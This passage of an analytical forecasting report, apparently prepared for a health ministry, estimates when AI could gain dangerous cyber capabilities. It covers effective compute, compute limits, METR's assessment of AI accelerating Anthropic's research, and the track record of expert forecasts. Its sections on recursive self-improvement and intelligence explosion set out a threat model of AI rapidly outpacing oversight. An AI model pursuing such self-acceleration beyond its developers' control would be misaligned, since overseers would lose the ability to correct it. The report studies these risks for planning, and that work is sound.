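The totals agree because all three estimates explain the same past progress. Combining a high efficiency figure from one study with a high value for compute from another would count some of that progress twice. Because the estimates are based on past progress, effective compute mostly reproduces the trend in capability while inputs keep growing as before, and is more informative when an input changes.

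If training compute stopped growing tomorrow, for instance, capability would still rise by 0.26 to 0.40 a year on these figures. A capability the ministry expected in two years would then take three to four and a half years. The delay could be longer, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, or shorter if AI systems take over more of the research.

### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

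OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. But GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about a year's progress. By their central estimate, getting the same gain from compute alone would have taken 28 times as much. A forecast based only on training compute would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

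Much of the gain probably came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks. The 2022 formula can't be used to estimate what this practice adds, because it covers only the earlier stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Total training compute isn't enough either, since two models with the same total can differ greatly in how much of it went into practice. Ho and colleagues found that a trend forecast made in September 2024 would also have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when every model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

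A model's capabilities also depend on the computing power used to run it. With more, it can work on a problem for longer, or make many attempts and keep one that passes a check. Krajewski and colleagues found that, on two programming tests, extra attempts helped more when the model had been trained with more computing power. A forecast for the ministry therefore has to specify how much computing power an attacker can use to run the model, as well as how much the developer used to train it.

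Some models also learn from the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation. Their own training compute understates what went into them, so Ho and colleagues left these models out of their efficiency estimates. Training compute figures are missing for the closed 2026 models in Costa's audit.

### What limits on chips, power and money can show

Inputs have an advantage over capabilities because companies have to build and pay for them in advance. Sarma and colleagues therefore count computing trends among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value. They also want independent researchers to test compute-based models as rigorously as others test climate models.

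The power supply of a data centre puts a ceiling on the training run it can support:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{power} \times \text{operations per joule} \times \text{share in use} \times \text{time}$$

A data center drawing one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a 100-day training run, or 1,400 times the compute used to train PaLM. This illustration uses round numbers. It assumes that the chips perform a trillion operations per joule, including the energy for cooling, and that training uses 40% of their capacity.

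Fivefold yearly growth would require a company to use 25 times as much computing power in two years. If chips become twice as efficient and the training run still lasts 100 days, the run would need 12.5 gigawatts. That would take more than eight million chips, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and cost $500 billion, assuming $40 billion per gigawatt. By the 2022 formula, the run would also need about five times as much text.

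A planner can compare these requirements with the power plants, chip factories and budgets that companies have already committed to. Because large sites take years to build, the comparison gives a useful upper limit for the next two or three years. It is less useful after that because companies will have had time to build more. Companies can also raise the limit by training for longer or linking several sites.

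The ministry can't use the limit to predict when a model will gain a particular capability. Even if the ministry knew that no training run could grow more than 25-fold in two years, effective compute could still grow 225-fold or 6,400-fold. Nobody knows how much effective compute a model needs to break into a hospital network, and an existing model might be able to do so with better software and a larger budget for running it.

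## When AI speeds up its own development

An effective-compute forecast that assumes algorithmic efficiency will triple every year bases that rate on past progress. But researchers at AI companies now use AI systems to look for better algorithms, so better models can speed up work on the next ones. If this effect is strong, a forecast with a fixed rate will give dates for dangerous capabilities that are too late, and the error will be larger for more distant dates.

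### The feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this model, yearly progress depends on the amount of research labour and on past discoveries. Past discoveries can speed up progress by providing better tools, or slow it down because people tend to find the easy ideas first. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, and steady progress has taken an ever larger research effort.

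AI adds research labour that nobody has to hire. Better algorithms make a model more capable, and the model then helps to find further improvements. Whether this outweighs the shortage of easy ideas depends on a few elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *Ȧ* the yearly improvement in it and *C* the capability of the models, growth sustains itself when

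$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. The product is the feedback loop through AI, which is how much efficiency raises capability times how much capability raises the yearly improvement. The total must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate, because when efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement must also double just to keep the growth rate constant.

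Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.5%. The total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the growth rate falls by about 19% each time efficiency doubles. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, so that the 0.5 becomes 1, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises by about 7% with each doubling. These numbers are made up, but they show how a moderate change in AI's usefulness could turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

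The condition is strict because it assumes that the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stay fixed. AI could double the pace of progress while a company's computing power keeps growing, and the loop could still be too weak to sustain itself. Even full automation of research wouldn't guarantee an acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could rise fast enough to prevent one. That possibility undercuts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

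The elasticities can also change. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks: human judgement, if AI agents can write code but can't choose what to try; computing power for experiments, for training or for running the agents; and data. Any of these could end an acceleration, even one that had met the condition for a while.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI companies hold most of the data that would settle the matter. The closest outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

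Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of merged code and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not get unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

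The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the values for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also draws on other data and judges overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

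METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, so without AI's help progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Luisa Rodriguez of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. The index steepened at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is also consistent with AI being a cause. But staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and seldom by contributing entirely on its own.

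Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the main reasons for the 80%. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The staff who worked on the project also disagreed among themselves, and the estimate of a doubling is the view of most of them.

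The part that outsiders can see is sensitive to how the analyst handles it:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's index with its newest internal models | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's model card for Haiku 5.5, without those models | 1.7 times |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
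| Toby Ord, allowing for one unusually large training run | about 1.4 times |

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A line through the scores then looks steeper even if the pace before and after the jump has hardly changed. Rodriguez calls this the strongest objection she has seen.

The data also cover only one year since the change. If Anthropic's index varied as much from year to year as the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, about one year in eleven would show doubled progress by chance. The index may well be steadier than the cost of solar panels, but a single fast year is still weak evidence of a new permanent rate.

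Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were just the evidence Anthropic had left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. The safest reading of the public evidence seems to be a pace between 1.4 and 2 times the old one. Someone who trusts METR's judgement of the redacted evidence has good reason to use the higher figure.

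### From double the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers there by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on effective compute. If training compute keeps to its old growth, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed. Where they used to supply half of normal progress, they must now come three times as fast (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). Where they used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.
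2. Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a fixed power. Here output is the square root of labour times experimental computing. If the computing stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
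3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that the gain is now "maybe" tenfold, and calls the figure very uncertain.

A tenfold gain is like giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes, rather than the help of nine other researchers.

The first two steps amount to one formula:

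$$\text{gain in labour} = \left(1 + \frac{v-1}{s}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here *v* is the overall speed-up, *s* is the share of normal progress that came from better algorithms, and *λ* is the weight of labour in finding them. The next table begins with *v* = 2, *s* = ½ and *λ* = ½, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Speed-up in algorithms | Gain in labour |
|---|---|---|
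| None | 3 times | 9 times |
| The overall pace is 1.4 times the old one | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| The overall pace is 3 times the old one | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI causes only 80% of the speed-up | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| Algorithms supplied two-thirds of normal progress | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| Labour has a weight of two-thirds | 3 times | 5.2 times |
| Labour has a weight of one-third | 3 times | 27 times |
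| Experiments get twice the computing power of the old trend | 3 times | 4.5 times |

The answer depends most on the weight of labour and on the overall speed-up, which is disputed. The last row matters because METR's public finding concerns the computing power used for training. If Anthropic also increased its computing power for experiments faster than before, AI accounts for less of the speed-up.

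The third step is harder to estimate. Suppose total research effort previously had to double every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady pace. At three times that pace, it has to double every four months. After half a year, the company needs twice as much effort as it would have at the old pace. If all the extra effort has to come from labour, the gain in labour has to be four times larger, which turns the 9 into 36. If algorithms improve at only twice the old pace, the same reasoning turns the 4 into 8. Cotra's tenfold is therefore near the low end of what her assumptions can produce.

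The high results are a reason for alarm, but also a reason to doubt the premises. If labour has a weight of only one-third, AI would need to have sped up every researcher by a factor of 27, more than double what Anthropic's staff report. It is more plausible that AI caused less of the acceleration, or that it also makes experiments cheaper, an effect the formula leaves out.

### What staff report about their own speed-up

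Cotra notes that her tenfold figure agrees well with what Anthropic's employees say. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* For an earlier model, heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times, according to a thread quoted by the forum user wunan.

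The agreement is weak support. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

People can also misjudge whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of METR's 2025 randomised trial, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

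The tools have improved a great deal since then, and repeating the trial has become difficult. When METR (2026) tried, some developers withheld the tasks that AI would help with most because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Leaving out those tasks makes a trial underestimate the benefit of AI, so some errors in this research overestimate it and others underestimate it.

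Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, which is still far below twelvefold. For example, if coding and all other work counted equally and combined as in Cotra's model, eight times as much code with the rest unchanged would multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. The argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with its conclusion.

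### Whether the loop sustains itself

Rodriguez describes what could happen if the acceleration compounds: two years of progress in one year, then in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. The first step took until October 2026. All the later ones, however many there are, would fit into the next 12 months, because 6 + 3 + 1½ + … adds up to 12. If each step takes half as long as the last, growth reaches infinity on a definite date, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion. Cotra likewise finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

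The result depends on each step taking half as long as the one before, which nobody has observed. If each step took 80% as long instead, the remaining steps would need four years. If ideas get harder to find fast enough, the steps will start to take longer again. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in its current view.

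In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used public data to estimate the strength of the loop. In their model, growth sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on AI engineers' reports of their own speed-up. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that it has been getting stronger and could become so soon. If the engineers overstate their gains, the true figure is lower than 9%.

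This conflicts with Cotra less than it seems to, because someone can accept Cotra's tenfold gain and still think that progress would slow down again if computing power stopped growing. Epoch's index rose by about 24 points between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If AI gave researchers no speed-up at the start of that period and a tenfold one at the end, productivity rose by an average of about 10% per point, well short of 15%. The latest points could have brought more than the early ones, however, and the calculation treats Cotra's labour gain and the paper's productivity as the same thing, which is only roughly right.

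### Different data and different models of research

The public record shows much less acceleration than METR found, perhaps a real increase but not a doubling. On Epoch's index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Using the score of 174 that Globaia lists for November, the rate would be about 19 points a year if Epoch still fixes GPT-5 at 150.

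Part of the gap exists because the indexes include different models. METR had scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, and including them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. According to the newsletter thezvi, these internal models rule out the argument, still possible from released models alone, that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

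The indexes also differ in what they compare. Epoch follows the best model from any company, while METR compared Anthropic with its own past. A company that went from 10 points a year to 19 would show a 1.9-fold acceleration, even if the frontier advanced at a steady 15. METR raises this possibility, noting that Anthropic may have been catching up and that its progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. Access to other companies' internal scores would help a lot to settle this part of the dispute.

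Anthropic revised its public estimates as the data came in. In its August risk report, it stated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, while METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez. In September the company still did not report a sustained doubling, and its model card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed its own threshold for acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it.

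The disagreement about what happens next concerns how research works, so more data of this kind would not resolve it. Cotra expects gains in labour to keep turning into faster progress. Someone who thinks that experiments matter more than labour, or that ideas are running out quickly, can accept every number from METR and still expect the acceleration to fade. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the data that would help most, such as how research spending divides between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

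It is also unclear how far the acceleration extends beyond tasks that are easy to grade. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code for AI training, from the broad ones that most economic work needs, and the loop could speed up progress on narrow capabilities alone. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raises a similar doubt in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Even acceleration limited to narrow capabilities could put the health ministry at risk, because breaking into a network is closer to coding than to most office work.

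Whether progress speeds up by a factor of 1.4 or 2 matters more to the ministry than the argument about superintelligence. Suppose an AI system able to break into the ministry's old networks was three years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025. At 1.4 times that pace, it would arrive in 26 months, just after the two-year replacement project ends. At twice the pace, it would arrive in 18 months, six months before the project ends. If progress kept halving its own timetable, the system would arrive in less than eight months, and only measures the ministry can put in place this winter would help. These dates are for a model inside Anthropic, so criminals would probably have to wait longer.

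## Expert judgement and the record of past forecasts

The health ministry's three dates, about eight, 18 and 26 months away, depend on how much AI keeps speeding up its own development. We can't determine that from public data, so someone has to judge how likely each pace is. Forecasters collect such judgements in several ways, and enough of their past forecasts have reached their target dates to be worth checking against what happened.

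### How forecasters gather judgement

Surveys collect forecasts from more people than any other method. Grace and colleagues ran one for AI Impacts, a research group that repeats it every year or two. Unlike a curve through past scores, a survey can draw on researchers' knowledge of work that has not yet affected any benchmark, and the spread of answers shows how unsettled the field is. But knowing AI well does not make someone good at predicting when advances will happen.

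Interviews record forecasters' reasons as well as their numbers. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants mostly described the same sequence, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project, then runs whole projects. They disagreed widely about when this would happen and how fast.

Panel organisers question the same people repeatedly, so they can score early answers and track how opinions change. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 169 forecasters deliberated in four stages over four months. Panels can also answer "what if" questions. For METR's *Forecasting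 impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects of several hypothetical developments, though a group that small can show only where people disagree.

On prediction platforms such as Metaculus, volunteers answer questions that have written rules for settling them, and can revise their forecasts whenever news arrives. The drawback is that forecasters research the questions shallowly. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that platforms pay forecasters little or nothing, and that Metaculus's scoring rewarded people for answering many questions.

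Scenario authors write down a chain of assumptions that readers can change. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Their main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI for which AI Futures Project expects the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest model in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) needs only three numbers:

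$$\text{months} = T \times \log_2\left(\frac{U_{\text{target}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

*U* is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and *T* is the doubling time of *U* − 1, the speed that AI adds. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up of an automated coder at 20. The table measures time from August 2026, when the update came out, and changes one number at a time.

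| Assumption changed | Months | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present speed-up of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs a speed-up of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The full model also makes estimates from METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave him nearly the same date and took this as a reason for some extra confidence. The agreement is a weak reason because he chose the inputs to all three. The authors say that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

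### Current forecasts and their targets

| Forecast | Target | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | A commercial AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100. If it happens, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
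| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | The same for every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus question list, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus question list, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
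| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's date comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Halstead's from the August update.

Much of the spread comes from the forecasts having different targets. An AI company could do without its software engineers years before AI outperforms nearly all lawyers, accountants and managers. The AI Futures Project also clarified in August that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The Institute's question doesn't include that assumption, and it adds a limit on cost.

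The Institute's 2050 date is also easy to misquote because it assumes that the event happens before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. An overall chance of 50% therefore corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5%. The experts' conditional dates were 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%, so interpolating puts the overall 50% date around 2057. Strictly speaking, the panelists were forecasting whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not whether it would exist. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of *Introducing LEAP* after critics objected that it had presented another forecast of this kind as an ordinary probability.

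Forecasters still disagree when they are asked about the same target. The same spring survey asked when a model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

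Some of the remaining disagreement between forecasters comes from intuition. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland use the same model to forecast the same milestone, but at the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, while Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In an exchange about an earlier version of that gap, one of the AI Futures Project authors attributed the biggest difference outside the model's parameters to "vibes". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents was leading to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while the author felt that progress was slower.

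Other disagreements have a clearer source. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what high scores mean. More benchmark results would therefore not resolve their disagreement.

Individual forecasters' dates also move a lot. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI automating coding and then reaching superintelligence within 2027. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the project's new model gave May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, the project announced in the title of an update that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All" (listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly,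 There’s No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that people who changed their minds over METR's report should have done so months earlier, since the AI companies had been describing the same acceleration. Many forecasts moved in November, but mostly in response to the same report, so they are not independent confirmations of one another.

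### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster's record is the best reason to trust one of these dates over another. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores as follows:

- The event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- The event doesn't happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

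Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, and checking it takes many results. If a well-calibrated forecaster calls ten events 70% likely, 50% to 90% of them could easily happen. With a hundred events, the range narrows to about 61% to 79%. A set of AI questions provides less evidence than the same number of independent questions, because one unexpectedly good model can settle several AI questions at once.

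Hardly any long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates, so nobody knows whether forecasters who say "50% by 2050" are right half the time. Results from other fields are mixed. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. In a later study, experts forecasting slow-moving political changes 25 years ahead scored 0.07 (lower is better). Low scores are easier to get on such questions because the changes are rare. If an event happens 5% of the time, someone who knows only that and always answers 5% scores just under 0.05.

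Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to evaluate. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who always answers 0% has a better Brier score than one who correctly answers 2%. Even after 50 years that include one catastrophe, their average scores are nearly the same, at 0.0200 and 0.0196 respectively (lower is better), although only the second forecaster would have given the ministry any reason to prepare.

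### Where forecasters were too cautious

Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad were far off. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

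When the Institute's spring 2026 panel survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast and close to the other two. If the horizon doubles every 131 to 196 days, it would pass eight hours between November 2026 and the end of January 2027. The experts' median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030, which would require progress to slow drastically.

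Ajeya Cotra examines her own forecasting error in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). On 14 January, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had a horizon of about 12 hours. Although this was half her median, she no longer found it plausible that the horizon would double only once in the remaining ten months, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

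The choice of trend made a large difference to her forecast. Starting from about five hours, she would get 16 hours by the end of 2026 using the doubling time since 2019, 43 hours using the doubling time since 2024, and 54 hours using the pace of 2025 alone. She had relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. She now thinks the latest year would have been a better guide than the previous seven, though a single fast year can also mislead. METR's figures above 16 hours are unreliable, so it may never be possible to score her forecast cleanly.

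A larger test came from a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
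| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The group was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and overestimated another. Its largest benchmark error was on Cybench, the benchmark closest to the ministry's problem. Some forecasters ignored the existing trend, and others assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests for fear of scrutiny.

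The group also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The group's average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to prove much. The 30% forecast was low because forecasters doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help. Epoch AI sees the same error in a 2025 study of biological risk, where superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help.

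### Where forecasters were too early

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for its authors to grade it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated, for each prediction, how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, and put the overall pace at about 65% of that predicted. By August, AI Futures Project had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%, and it used 75% for its projections.

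The single percentage is an average of widely varying results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the scenario's 85%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace in the authors' model but 0.66 times the pace in their published graph; the two figures differ because the graph contained an error. The overall percentage also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting all 15 equally gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the authors averaged by category.

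The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research, but that grade is ambiguous. One of the authors explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that it is low mostly because they have revised their estimate of the speed-up at the starting point. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and the team accepted that so much detail made any particular part less likely to come true. The scenario was therefore not quite a forecast, and grading it at 65% does not mean that its authors' median dates were too early by the same amount.

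Anthropic's forecast is more ambitious, and its deadline is close. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, made this testable by specifying that powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all AI research, virtually all remote scientific work at any given company, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. Under this test, the forecast has failed if AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

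The author, Ryan Greenblatt, gave it a 6% chance. He also worked backwards from it to milestones that Anthropic should expect, though the company never endorsed them. By September 2026, AI would make research engineers about five times as fast and complete most engineering tasks that take many months. By December it would automate nearly all research engineering, and by February 2027 nearly all AI research.

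At the end of November 2026, the public evidence falls short of the September milestone. OpenAI's agents still could not finish most two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, and METR gave little weight to the staff polls that suggest a large speed-up at Anthropic. But the forecast has not been ruled out. According to *2027*, by the Random Archivist, OpenAI now rates a new model, Astra 6.2, as having "High" capability for AI self-improvement.

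Greenblatt's own argument has also held up only in part. His main reason for doubt was that, on METR's trend, the horizon would reach only 16 hours at 50% success, and 3 hours at 80%, by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached both by May. So far, progress has been slower than Anthropic forecast but faster than the trend Greenblatt cited against it.

### Should every date move earlier?

The misses on the Olympiad, Cybench and time horizons suggest that forecasters have been too cautious and that a planner should simply bring every date forward. Past revisions give this some support. AI Impacts' date for machines that do every task better than people moved 13 years earlier between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, then another five years earlier by December 2024. Forecasters who can predict which way their next revision will go are not fully using their evidence and should make the change now. Sarma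 and colleagues find the same shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They think this strengthens the signal, although all these methods share serious limitations.

But long-range milestones that have already arrived are a biased sample. A perfectly calibrated panel might give each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2040. About ten would then arrive by the end of 2026, all of them long before their median date. Anyone who judged the panel by those ten alone, ignoring the 90 still outstanding, would wrongly conclude that it was far too cautious.

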